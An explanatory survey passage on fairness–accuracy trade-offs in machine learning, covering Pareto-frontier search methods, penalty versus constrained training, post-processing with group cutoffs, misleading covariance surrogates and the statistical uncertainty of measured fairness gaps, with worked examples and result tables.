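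$$d=\alpha\nabla L+(1-\alpha)\nabla G,\qquad\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,d,$$

where α, between 0 and 1, makes d as short as possible. It may seem odd to want a short vector, but the shortest one has a useful property: unless it is zero, a small step against it lowers both objectives.

Suppose ∇L = (1, 0) and ∇G = (−2, 1), so the objectives conflict. With equal weights, the combined gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the gap but raises the loss. The shortest combination puts weight α = 0.7 on ∇L and equals (0.1, 0.3). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.1, so a small step of size η against it lowers both the loss and the gap by about 0.1η.

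The vector d becomes zero when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Any small step that improves one objective then worsens the other, and training stops. This can happen inside a dent in the frontier, so multi-gradient methods can find models that weighted sums miss. Two of these methods did so in Hu and colleagues' experiment on robot torques.

The developer can't control where training stops, though. In the cosine example, the gradients are opposite at every x between the endpoints, so a multi-gradient method that starts there never moves. The stopping point may also be only locally good, with better models elsewhere.

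Liu and Vicente used this dependence on the starting point to search the frontier with an algorithm called PF-SMG. The algorithm starts with a list of five random models. In each round, it takes a few steps from every model on the list, repeating this more than once per model. Each step uses a random batch of data, so the repeated attempts end in different places. The algorithm then deletes dominated models, thins out crowded areas of the frontier and begins another round. It stops when the list exceeds 1,500 models or any path exceeds 1,000 steps.

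A comparison of PF-SMG with the ε sweep used 40 datasets, 20 synthetic and 20 drawn from Adult. The sweep was slightly better on purity, the share of a method's models that no model from the other method dominates. PF-SMG spread its models more evenly and used less computing time per non-dominated model. It also did better on hypervolume, a common measure of the whole frontier's quality.

With two objectives, hypervolume is the area between the frontier and a fixed bad point. If the bad point has an error of 1 and a gap of 1, the lender's three classifiers have a hypervolume of 0.873. Removing B lowers this by only 0.0016, even though B is the only intermediate choice. A set of classifiers can therefore have a high hypervolume and still be missing trade-offs, especially when the bad point is far away.

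The comparison shows that PF-SMG is efficient, but it doesn't test whether the method can find dents in the frontier, because the logistic loss and the squared covariance were both convex. A non-convex test used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. The most accurate model wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, and for 17.5% of white defendants who did not. With zero covariance, the rates were 28% and 23%, so a gap of five percentage points remained even though the surrogate had reached its ideal value. However, Liu and Vicente measured these rates on the same people they used for training.

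PF-SMG keeps a model on its list if no other model on the list dominates it, but models it never found may still be better. On the Adult dataset, Wilms and Heitz found that group-specific cutoffs beat PF-SMG. They also found that PF-SMG's solutions were somewhat scattered when they replaced the surrogate with the actual difference in acceptance rates.

PF-SMG is more attractive with three or more objectives, because a sweep would need a separate run for every combination of limits. Liu and Vicente used PF-SMG on the Adult dataset to trade accuracy against both the sex gap and the race gap, and found no conflict between the two gaps. A three-objective frontier is harder to read than a curve, but it can show that two requirements are compatible when people expected them to conflict.

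### Aiming for a chosen trade-off

Exact Pareto search restores some of the developer's control over a multi-gradient method by letting them specify a preference vector, which sets the ratio between the two objectives. If the current model is far from that ratio, the algorithm first moves toward it, even if this temporarily worsens one objective. It then lowers both objectives while keeping the ratio.

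The result is a Pareto-optimal model with the chosen ratio, if one exists. Chebyshev scalarisation is meant to find the same model when it places the corner of the rectangle on the frontier. In the cosine example, a preference for equal values gives x = π/4. None of the lender's three classifiers has equal rescaled values, but B comes closest.

Exact Pareto search is more complicated than a weighted sum, so some researchers use the weighted sum instead. In *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025) train a network to edit the parameters of other networks, so that each edited network meets a requirement such as a small equalised-odds gap while its predictions change as little as possible. They combine these two objectives in a weighted sum for simplicity, and acknowledge that it cannot reach every solution on a non-convex frontier.

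Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trace a frontier by varying the weight in a weighted sum. At the same equalised-odds gap on the Adult dataset, their edits changed the networks' predictions less than several post-processing methods did. The weighted sum therefore beat those methods, but the comparison doesn't show whether an exact search would have found better trade-offs.

### One network for every weight

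Training a separate network for each point is wasteful when neighbouring networks are almost the same. A loss-conditional network takes the penalty weight λ as an extra input, alongside the applicant's features. At each training step, the algorithm draws λ at random and improves the network for that value. Over the whole run, it minimises the average

$$\mathbb E_\lambda\big[L(\theta,\lambda)+\lambda\,G(\theta,\lambda)\big].$$

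After training, the developer can vary λ and measure the error and the gap at each setting without retraining. Taufiq and colleagues (2024) used networks of this kind to estimate fairness–accuracy curves with confidence intervals.

This saves computing time but does not fix the weighted sum's limitation. A perfectly trained network would act like A for every λ below 1/3 and like C for every λ above it. A real network usually changes smoothly with λ, so it would pass through intermediate models in a narrow band around 1/3, but the training objective does not ensure that these models are good. Replacing the sum with the Chebyshev score would remove the limitation in principle, though one network would still have to represent every trade-off well.

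A related approach uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (2025), Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues trained hypernetworks for classifiers that flag toxic posts. On one dataset, a classifier built on the language model BERT and optimised only for overall accuracy correctly classified 90.4% of posts by white authors but 84.5% of posts by African American authors.

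They wrote a smooth loss for this difference in accuracy and used hypernetworks to trade it against overall accuracy. They argue for computing the full frontier because the people affected may not know which trade-off they want until they have seen some real ones.

Gupta and colleagues report that they recovered the full frontier for three types of network, on two datasets and with three fairness losses. This is hard to check because nobody knows the true frontier of a large language model. But their results do show that the approach works with models much bigger than the logistic regressions used in many fairness experiments.

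### Searching without gradients

Evolutionary algorithms need no gradients, so they can use the true error and the true gap instead of surrogates. The widely used NSGA-II keeps a population of candidate models. It makes new candidates by combining and randomly changing existing ones, then keeps those that few others dominate, favoring a diverse set. It can find models in dents in the frontier because it compares candidates on each objective instead of adding the objectives up.

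Evolutionary methods need a large number of evaluations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that they scale poorly to large neural networks, and gives this as one reason deep learning relies mostly on weighted sums. Singh and colleagues add that these algorithms need a lot of tuning, may give different answers on different runs, and tend to end near the frontier rather than on it.

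Bayesian optimisation makes better use of a small number of training runs. It usually searches over a model's settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, and leaves the training procedure unchanged. After each run, it updates a statistical model that predicts the error and the gap for untried settings, and tries the most promising settings next.

Changing only a model's settings can change its fairness a lot. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2021) tried random settings for random forests that predict reoffending. One forest had an accuracy of 0.69 and an unfairness of 0.13, while another had an accuracy of 0.67 and an unfairness of 0.04. Settings that keep a model simple had the largest effect. This is plausible because a simpler model is less able to pick up differences between groups, though a model so simple that it treats everyone the same is useless.

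### When is the whole frontier worth finding?

A developer who already knows the limit needs only one point. For this case, Perrone and colleagues choose the setting x that maximises

$$\text{(expected improvement in accuracy at }x)\times P\big(G(x)\le\varepsilon\big).$$

The second factor steers the search away from settings that would probably break the limit. On the Adult dataset, with random forests and a demographic parity gap of at most 0.05, this search found better models within the limit than two Bayesian methods that map the frontier, given the same number of training runs. The frontier methods found a better frontier overall but used many of their runs on models that broke the limit. The comparison appears to rest on one example run of each method.

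Mapping the frontier can work nearly as well if the training runs use little compute. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness* (2020), largely the same team (Schmucker, Donini and colleagues) start many random settings with very little training, keep the best third, train those three times as long, and repeat. To rank settings without favouring one trade-off, they score each setting under 100 random weightings of the objectives and use its best score.

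| Data and model, gap at most 0.10 | Error, known limit | Error, frontier search |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, boosted trees | 0.160 | 0.159 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| COMPAS, boosted trees | 0.313 | 0.310 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.316 | 0.324 |

The largest difference is for the neural network on COMPAS, where the search that was given the limit did better. The other differences are very small. If the limit later changes from 0.10 to 0.05, the frontier search has already found models that meet it, whereas the other search has to be run again. Schmucker and colleagues also found that plain random search was surprisingly competitive with the elaborate Bayesian methods.

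The methods differ in how much they cost, which models they can find, and what the developer uses to choose among them.

| Method | Training cost | Coverage with exact training | How one chooses a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε sweep | one run per limit | every Pareto-optimal model | by the allowed gap |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | one run per weight | every Pareto-optimal model, and some dominated ones | by the ratio of rescaled objectives |
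| PF-SMG | one long run with many paths | can enter dents, but depends on starting points and chance | from the finished list |
| Exact Pareto search | one run per preference vector | a model for each ratio that the frontier contains | by the ratio of objectives |
| Loss-conditional network | one run, usually longer | no unsupported points if trained on a weighted sum | by turning λ after training |
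| Evolutionary or Bayesian search | many runs | can enter dents, but without a guarantee | from the finished list |

The limit in an ε sweep is the easiest of these choices to explain to outsiders, because it is a gap in acceptance rates or error rates. A Chebyshev weight of 0.5 depends on how the developer rescaled the objectives, so the developer has to train and measure the model to find out what gap it gives. For two objectives and a network that trains in half an hour, a sweep of 20 limits takes ten hours on one machine, and the developer can run all 20 in parallel on several. The more complicated methods are easier to justify when each run takes days, when there are three or more objectives, or when the people choosing want to try many trade-offs before they decide.

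## Which formulation does best in direct comparisons?

Direct comparisons do not show that constrained training reaches better trade-offs than a well-tuned penalty, although it usually needs less tuning. In the largest experiment, neither formulation beat the simpler approach of choosing the model with the most accurate scores and then adjusting each group's cutoff.

### Penalties and constraints on census data

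Kliachkin and colleagues used US Census data to compare penalties with constraints. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their Oklahoma data cover 17,917 people in two groups, white and non-white. They trained a small neural network, without race as an input, on 80% of these people, used another 10% to choose its settings and tested it on the rest.

The constrained methods limited the difference between the groups' average cross-entropy to 0.005. Two of them, ALM and SSL-ALM, are augmented Lagrangian methods. Switching Subgradient takes a step to reduce the difference when it is too large, and otherwise takes a step to reduce the main loss. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction intended to reduce both. The two baselines were plain training and training with a penalty from the *fairret* library.

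The table gives average test results over ten runs; smaller is better in every column. The last column compares how often people with the same prediction really earn more than $50,000.

| Training | Error | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.209 | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 |
| Penalty | 0.211 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.223 | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 |
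| ALM | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.239 | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.212 | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 |

Compared with plain training, SSL-ALM improved all three fairness measures but raised the error rate by 1.4 percentage points. ALM came closest to demographic parity, but it raised the error rate by 3.5 points and more than tripled the gap in predictive values. Adding the penalty changed the results little. Stochastic Ghost was worse than SSL-ALM on every measure, and Switching Subgradient was slightly worse than plain training on every measure.

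Even SSL-ALM does little or no better on demographic parity than a simple random rule. The rule keeps the plain network's predictions, except that it predicts a low income for a random 15% of people. This shrinks the parity figure by 15%, to 0.083, the same as SSL-ALM's. Predicting a low income is wrong for at most 31% of people, so the rule's error would be at most 0.224, against SSL-ALM's 0.223. SSL-ALM does improve on the random rule for equalised odds, scoring 0.108 where the rule would score 0.132.

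The constraint limited a gap in losses, while the table measures gaps in decisions, and this is part of the problem. Switching Subgradient met its constraint better than any other method, with predictions bunched near the middle of the scale, which makes everybody's loss similar. The groups' predictions became much more alike, but many people stayed on the same side of the cutoff, so the decisions were as unequal as before.

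### How much tuning did each method need?

A second experiment used data from Virginia and five groups defined by marital status. It is a cleaner comparison because the penalty and the constraints used the same measure, the difference between each group's average loss and the mean of the five. The limit was 0.05. The table shows the main loss and the remaining violation on the data for choosing settings, for both states. (In Oklahoma, the penalty acted on differences in accuracy instead of loss.)

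| Data | Training | Loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | penalty, weight 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| Oklahoma | penalty, weight 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| Oklahoma | penalty, weight 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| Oklahoma | penalty, weight 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |
| Oklahoma | SSL-ALM, chosen settings | 0.447 | 0.007 |
| Virginia | penalty, weight 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Virginia | penalty, weight 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
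| Virginia | penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
| Virginia | SSL-ALM, four settings | 0.530–0.542 | 0.000 |

On the Oklahoma data, the network trained almost normally with a penalty weight of 2 but learned almost nothing with a weight of 4, when its loss was close to that of an untrained network (about 0.7). On the Virginia data, a weight of 0.3 left a clear violation of the fairness limit, while 0.5 removed it but noticeably increased the loss. SSL-ALM met the Virginia limit with all four settings tried, and its loss hardly changed between them.

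But the penalty did well once tuned. With a weight of 0.4, it nearly met the Virginia limit and had a lower loss than SSL-ALM at any setting. Kliachkin and colleagues call the penalised and constrained results comparable, though the penalised network eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on test data. In Oklahoma, they chose a weight of 3 to satisfy the constraint as closely as possible. A weight of 1 would have been a stronger competitor to SSL-ALM, because it gave a lower loss and only a slightly larger violation, with the increase well within the variation between runs.

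The constrained methods that Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed also lack a convergence proof for neural network training, where random batches make the loss and the constraints noisy and the network makes both non-convex and non-smooth. The proof for SSL-ALM, for example, covers only linear constraints. *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Methods for Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) also says that this setting has no general method, and proposes a new algorithm that matched or outperformed existing ones in experiments.

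### A layer that enforces the limit

A network can also enforce the limit in its own final layer. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, add a "fairness layer" that takes the raw predictions z for a batch of people and replaces them with the closest predictions p that meet the limit:

$$\min_p\ \|p-z\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\big|\bar p_1-\bar p_0\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

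where p̄₁ and p̄₀ are the two groups' average predictions.

Suppose a batch contains 60 people from group 1, with an average prediction of 0.60, and 40 from group 0, with an average of 0.40. With ε = 0.05, the layer lowers every prediction in group 1 by 0.06 and raises every prediction in group 0 by 0.09. The averages become 0.54 and 0.49. The smaller group moves further because shifting its average changes fewer predictions.

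For a yes-or-no decision, these shifts have the same effect as giving each group its own cutoff. Unlike in post-processing, the network trains with the layer in place. When the limit is binding, the layer removes the part of the gradient that would push against the limit and leaves the rest unchanged. The network can therefore learn predictions that are accurate after the shift.

The guarantee covers average predictions, not decisions, so acceptance rates can still differ widely. The layer also needs each person's group as an input at prediction time, and the prediction depends on who else is in the batch. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a multiplier that carries over from one batch to the next, so that the average gap settles within the limit over time. Small batches can still reduce accuracy. In one test on photographs of faces, accuracy was 77% with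 batches of 256 but below 60% with batches of 14.

The main comparison used 32 synthetic datasets of 40,000 observations each, in which the model predicts a number. The datasets combined two settings for each of five properties, such as group size and noise. There were three baselines:

- *Projection* trained an ordinary network and applied the same adjustment only afterwards.
- *Penalty* used the smallest weight that met the limit on validation data.
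- *Strict Penalty* used a weight of 5,000.

The fairness layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of the 32 datasets, depending on batch sizes. Its median improvement over the baselines was about 8% with training batches of 2,000 and about 20% with smaller ones. It did worse on six to eight datasets where predictions also had to stay within a narrow range.

With large batches, the Penalty method broke the fairness limit on 11 of the 32 datasets, and on four of them the gap was more than 15 times the target. Troxell and colleagues left these 11 runs out of the loss comparison and marked them in black in the rankings. That is reasonable, since a model that breaks the limit can easily have a low loss. But the median improvement over Penalty therefore covers only 21 datasets, and the chart of losses alone doesn't show how often the penalty failed.

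The baselines were also weaker than they could have been. The paper calls its penalties Lagrangian, but their weights stayed fixed during training, so the experiments don't test an adaptive multiplier. The penalised networks also needed a sigmoid to keep their outputs within the allowed range, while the fairness layer did not, so some of the difference in results may come from the sigmoid rather than from the way fairness was enforced.

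On two sets of face photographs, the penalised networks were only about 50% and 55% accurate, roughly the same as giving everybody the same answer. Tuning had selected enormous penalty weights to meet very strict limits. When the limit for one of these sets was ten times looser, one penalised network rose from 50% to 70%. Projection, which adjusts an ordinary network after training, is a better comparison. The fairness layer usually beat it by 2–5% on these images, but on 1,200 employee records the two had almost the same squared error, 0.0834 and 0.0838. Training through the layer therefore helped, but Projection already achieved most of the result.

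### Cutoffs on the most accurate model

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked whether any training method beats post-processing the most accurate model available. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from the US Census, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people. On each dataset they compared 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, each with 50 random settings. The methods included two versions of the reductions approach, one a game with changing multipliers and the other a grid of fixed multipliers.

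They measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in true positive or false positive rates. On every dataset, post-processing one model matched or beat all the others at every level of unfairness, within statistical uncertainty.

Cruz and Hardt blame two errors for earlier findings that post-processing is inferior. One is that researchers usually applied it with no gap allowed, while the rival methods left some gap. A fair comparison lets both have the same gap r. Write fₛ and tₛ for the false and true positive rates of group s, πₛ for its share of the population and bₛ for its share of positive outcomes. The relaxed problem is then

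$$\min\ \sum_s\pi_s\big[(1-b_s)f_s+b_s(1-t_s)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad|f_a-f_b|\le r,\ \ |t_a-t_b|\le r$$

for every pair of groups a and b. The sum is the error rate, and each group's rates must be reachable with some cutoff, or a lottery between cutoffs, on the model's scores. This is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. Allowing a small gap can also remove the need for a lottery.

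The other mistake is comparing methods that start from models of different quality. Suppose constrained boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, have an error of 0.15 at a gap of 0.05, while a post-processed logistic regression has an error of 0.17 at the same gap. The lower error may be due to the trees producing better scores, not to constrained training.

To check, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" the constrained model by choosing the group cutoffs that give the lowest error, ignoring fairness. If the trees' error falls to 0.12 and the unconstrained logistic regression has an error of 0.14, the trees' scores were better to begin with, and the proper comparison is to post-process those scores.

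Ordinary training produced the model with the best unprocessed accuracy on only two of the five census datasets. On two others, the best model used a method that removes correlations with race from the input data, and on the fifth it came from the grid of fixed multipliers. Cruz and Hardt say that such methods succeed by finding more accurate scores. Chance may also have played a part, since each best model was chosen from 1,000. Either way, adjusting the best model's cutoffs was enough to trace the whole frontier.

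There is a good theoretical reason for this. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that post-processing a model's scores is close to optimal if the scores are close to the true probabilities. Boosted trees often produce such scores on tabular data, but a model with too little capacity may not. It might keep a feature that predicts well for the majority and discard one that predicts well for everybody, and no choice of cutoffs can recover the lost information. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that such examples can be constructed, but they found none in their data, which did not include images or text.

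### What have later studies found?

Later work mostly supports post-processing on tabular data. Wilms and Heitz found that it had an advantage on Adult, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports that it gave better trade-offs than changing the data or the training, on demographic parity and equal opportunity. The 2026 study used four datasets and three types of classifier, with synthetic data generated under a privacy guarantee. However, it used the better of two methods to represent post-processing, which favors post-processing unless the other approaches had the same choice.

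Combining fairness training with output adjustment seems to add little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* applied a fairness method during training until the fairness gap fell below a set value, then adjusted the outputs. The results generally lay between those of the two methods used alone.

The fairness layer's advantage over Projection on images is the main evidence against Cruz and Hardt's conclusion, and it suggests that training can still matter for images. The evidence is only indirect, because Projection keeps predictions close to the originals instead of choosing the most accurate cutoffs, and the fairness limit applied to average scores rather than error rates.

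Post-processing can also go wrong when models are already nearly fair, as Narla found. Because it randomizes decisions, the tool Narla tested gave different results on identical runs until the random seed was fixed.

For tabular data, a developer should usually focus on making scores accurate before adjusting the cutoffs. In two of Cruz and Hardt's experiments, the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. The extra time is hard to justify unless the result gives a better tradeoff between accuracy and fairness than post-processing, or post-processing is not an option.

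### When post-processing is unavailable

A lender may have group data from a past study but not on its application form. It can then train with a penalty or constraint, but it can't use group-specific cutoffs. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) notes that most other post-processing methods are also ruled out. The comparison by Cruz and Hardt doesn't show which training method is best in that case, because their post-processing always used group membership.

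Separate cutoffs can also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. Separate cutoffs are also hard to apply to images, because a photograph doesn't come with a label for the person's group.

Sometimes, though, only post-processing is possible. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) studies early warning systems whose vendor controls the model, so the user can't retrain it. Of the seven published methods first selected for the study, one still proved inapplicable.

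### How fair are these comparisons?

A comparison should give every method a similar chance to find good settings. For Oklahoma, Kliachkin and colleagues report 12 combinations of settings for Switching Subgradient, 12 for the augmented Lagrangian methods and 19 for Stochastic Ghost, but only seven for the penalty, one of which had a weight of zero. Cruz and Hardt tried 50 settings for each combination of methods. They compared the 1,000 models directly on test results, but chose the model for post-processing on validation data. This gave the rivals of post-processing a further advantage, which makes its success more convincing.

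Trying the same number of settings for each method is not enough for a sound comparison if other parts of the training differ. *Some Optimizers are More Equal* finds that RMSProp, a common training algorithm that adapts its step sizes, is more likely than plain stochastic gradient descent to produce a fair model, especially when group sizes are very unequal. A new fairness method with its own update rule may therefore do well partly because of its optimiser.

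Training is also random, so fairness varies from run to run. Roy and Mohapatra (2026), in *Fairness Uncertainty Quantification*, construct confidence intervals for a trained classifier's unfairness on test data. Such intervals matter when results are close, as in Oklahoma, where Stochastic Ghost did slightly worse than SSL-ALM on equalised odds. Its figure had a standard deviation of 0.059 over ten runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

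The measure used in training should also match the one used in the final comparison, as it did in Virginia but not in Oklahoma. Comparing whole curves is more informative than comparing single points. In Oklahoma, SSL-ALM was fairer than plain training but less accurate, so those two points alone can't rank the methods. Cruz and Hardt compared the rival models with a curve from post-processing, which gives the error at every allowed fairness gap.

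## Why can a model that met its fairness target in training miss it on new people?

A model can meet its fairness limit in training and still exceed it on new people for two reasons. Training may have limited a surrogate instead of the fairness gap itself. Even if training limited the actual gap, it did so only for the people in the training data, whose acceptance rates differ by chance from those of the population. Computing the gap from the model's decisions on the training data is enough to detect a bad surrogate, but measuring the effect of chance requires new data.

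### Equal average scores, unequal decisions

The covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues is a popular surrogate because it keeps the training problem convex. Write f for a person's score, with acceptance when f is above zero, and π₁ and π₀ for the two groups' shares of the data. The covariance between group and score is then

$$\operatorname{cov}(S,f)=\pi_1\pi_0\,(\bar f_1-\bar f_0),$$

where the bars mark group averages. Limiting the covariance therefore limits the difference in average scores. But an average doesn't determine how many people are above zero.

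| Group | Scores | Average score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 | 0 | 80% |
| 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0 | 20% |

The covariance here is zero, so the classifier meets even the strictest limit on covariance, but its demographic parity gap is 0.60. A sigmoid surrogate gives a closer estimate of that gap, especially when the sigmoid is steep. For these ten people, the ordinary sigmoid gives a gap of 0.18, while the version that multiplies scores by 50 gives 0.60.

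Adding 2 to every score has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold. Group 1's acceptance rate stays at 80%, but group 0's is now 100%, so the classifier favours group 0 instead. The covariance is still zero, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the difference between the groups' averages. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that this holds for every classifier under this kind of constraint.

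Shrinking the model's weights can also satisfy the covariance constraint without making any decision fairer. For a linear classifier, dividing all the weights by 100 divides every score, and so the covariance, by 100. No score changes sign, so every decision stays the same. The covariance shrinks because the constraint uses the raw score, which is the distance from the decision boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. Dividing the score by that length would leave only the distance, which doesn't change when the weights shrink, but it would make the constraint non-convex.

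Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, observed this failure while looking for ways to train fair classifiers on encrypted group data. One method, projected gradient descent, removes the part of each training step that would change a covariance already over its limit. It produced accurate classifiers that formally met the limit, but on most datasets the weights had simply shrunk and the groups' acceptance rates had not moved closer together.

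Cross-entropy normally works against such shrinking because it rewards confident correct predictions. In the same experiments, a multiplier adjusted during training brought the acceptance rates together on most datasets. So the covariance limit can work, but a model that meets it may still have different acceptance rates across groups.

### How misleading is the covariance on real data?

Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers with a covariance limit of zero, then counted their decisions on test data. The table shows averages over ten runs. The CelebA classifiers are linear and predict whether a person in a photograph is smiling. The others predict income and are more flexible because they score each person by similarity to up to 1,000 training examples.

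| Data | Training | Difference in average scores | Demographic parity gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | no constraint | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | covariance limit | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | SearchFair | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Adult | no constraint | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Adult | covariance limit | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Adult | SearchFair | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Dutch census | no constraint | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
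| Dutch census | covariance limit | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Dutch census | SearchFair | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

On Adult, the covariance limit almost eliminated the difference in average scores but lowered the true gap by only one percentage point. On CelebA, a strict limit would also have excluded the fairest classifier, because that classifier has a large difference in average scores.

The problem tends to be worse with flexible models, which can balance the groups' average scores by giving a few people extreme scores. This reduces accuracy only slightly and leaves most decisions unchanged. Lohaus and colleagues found that tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the true gap when regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) was weak, but did have an effect when it was stronger.

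A more elaborate approach uses surrogates to limit both an upper and a lower bound on the gap, which in theory guarantees a limit on the gap itself. But Lohaus and colleagues found that, on a small artificial dataset, no classifier could satisfy both bounds for any symmetric limit up to 1.13. The gap is a difference between two rates, so it can never exceed 1, and a limit above 1.13 guarantees nothing.

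Their own method, SearchFair, uses a surrogate only to guide training. It adds the signed surrogate to the loss with a penalty weight λ, trains the model, measures the true gap in the model's decisions, and adjusts λ by bisection until that gap is close to zero. The proxy-Lagrangian method similarly uses the surrogate to train the model and the true rate to adjust the penalty. Bisection works because the training objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The solution therefore changes continuously with λ, and under mild conditions so does the true gap. This means the gap passes through zero instead of jumping over it, as it does between A and C.

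SearchFair can still lose a lot of accuracy to reach parity. Its error of 0.24 on Adult is the same as that of a classifier that gives everybody the same answer. Tuning the covariance methods' other settings, such as the strength of regularisation, may also be enough without SearchFair. When Lohaus and colleagues chose these settings by looking at the true gap, the covariance methods became about as fair as SearchFair on most datasets, though they still failed on CelebA with linear classifiers.

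### A group of 200 people

Suppose the lender counts decisions correctly, on people who played no part in training. If r₁ and r₀ are the groups' acceptance rates and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of people tested, the standard error of the measured gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1}+\frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{n_0}}.$$

With 2,000 people in one group, 200 in the other and acceptance rates near one half, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.037. Almost all of it comes from the smaller group. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, or 0.073, which is more than the limit itself if ε = 0.05. A measured gap of 0.05 is therefore compatible with any true gap from 0.12 in favour of one group to 0.02 in favour of the other.

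A test of whether the measured gap is within 0.05 is therefore often wrong. A classifier with no true gap fails it about 18% of the time, and one with a true gap of 0.10 passes about 9% of the time.

Equal opportunity needs even more data, because it compares only people who would repay. If 80 of the 200 and 1,200 of the 2,000 would repay, and the true positive rates are near 80%, the margin of error grows to 0.09.

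As in small training batches, taking the absolute value makes the measured gap too large on average. If the true gap is zero, the measured absolute gap averages

$$\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\mathrm{SE}\approx0.8\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

The next table assumes that the larger group is ten times the size of the smaller one and that both have acceptance rates near one half.

| People tested in the smaller group | 95% margin | Average absolute gap when the true gap is zero |
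|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.145 | 0.059 |
| 200 | ±0.073 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | ±0.033 | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | ±0.015 | 0.006 |

The bias shrinks when the true gap is large compared with the standard error, because the signed gap then rarely changes sign. With 200 people in the smaller group and a true gap of 0.10, the average absolute gap is 0.1001.

Taking the largest of several differences increases the bias. With two groups of 200 people each and no true difference, the measured gap averages four percentage points. With four such groups, the largest gap between any two groups averages about seven points.

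### Fitting the limit to the training data

The gap measured on training data usually understates the gap on new people, because training selects parameters that make the gap small for the people in the training data. A flexible model can shrink the training gap partly by fitting chance patterns in the sample. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints over penalties, accept that a constraint met on training data need not hold on new data.

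Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, propose using two datasets. They divide the training data in half. The first half trains the model's parameters for the current multipliers, and the second half determines whether the multipliers rise or fall:

$$\theta\ \text{lowers}\ L_{\text{first}}+\lambda\,\tilde G_{\text{first}},\qquad \lambda\ \text{follows}\ G_{\text{second}}-\varepsilon.$$

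As before, G̃ is the surrogate and G is the counted gap. The version with guarantees uses more elaborate updates. The second half of the data influences the model only through the multipliers, one number for each constraint, so the model can hardly fit chance patterns in that half. Post-processing has a similar advantage when a developer fits a few cutoffs on held-out data.

Cotter and colleagues prove that the error in the constraints then depends on the number of constraints and the size of the second half, but not on the model's complexity. The bound is too loose to certify a limit of 0.05 at ordinary sample sizes. For two equally large groups, 10,000 people in the second half, 95% confidence and an optimisation tolerance of 0.01, it allows an error of roughly 0.13 in the gap.

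In experiments, the method usually did much better than that. Cotter and colleagues compared it with training on all the data at once, on four datasets with 100 runs each. The table shows the largest violation of any constraint on test data. A negative number means the model more than met every constraint.

| Data | Violation, unconstrained | Violation, one dataset | Violation, two datasets | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets |
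|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities | 0.300 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 0.173 | 0.199 |
| Adult | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.169 |
| COMPAS | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.353 | 0.378 |
| Matching business records | 0.278 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.222 | 0.221 |

On the first three datasets, both methods met every constraint in training. Splitting the data brought the test results closer to the target but raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, partly because it left only half as many examples for training the model's parameters. The business records had 19 constraints, including one for each of 16 countries, and neither method fully met them even in training.

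On COMPAS, the unconstrained network violated the equal opportunity constraints by only 0.004 in training but by 0.046 on test data. Its error also rose from 22% to 35%, so it had memorised part of the training data. A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity. Memorising outcomes can therefore make a network look fair as well as accurate in training, which leaves a constraint checked on the same data with almost nothing to correct.

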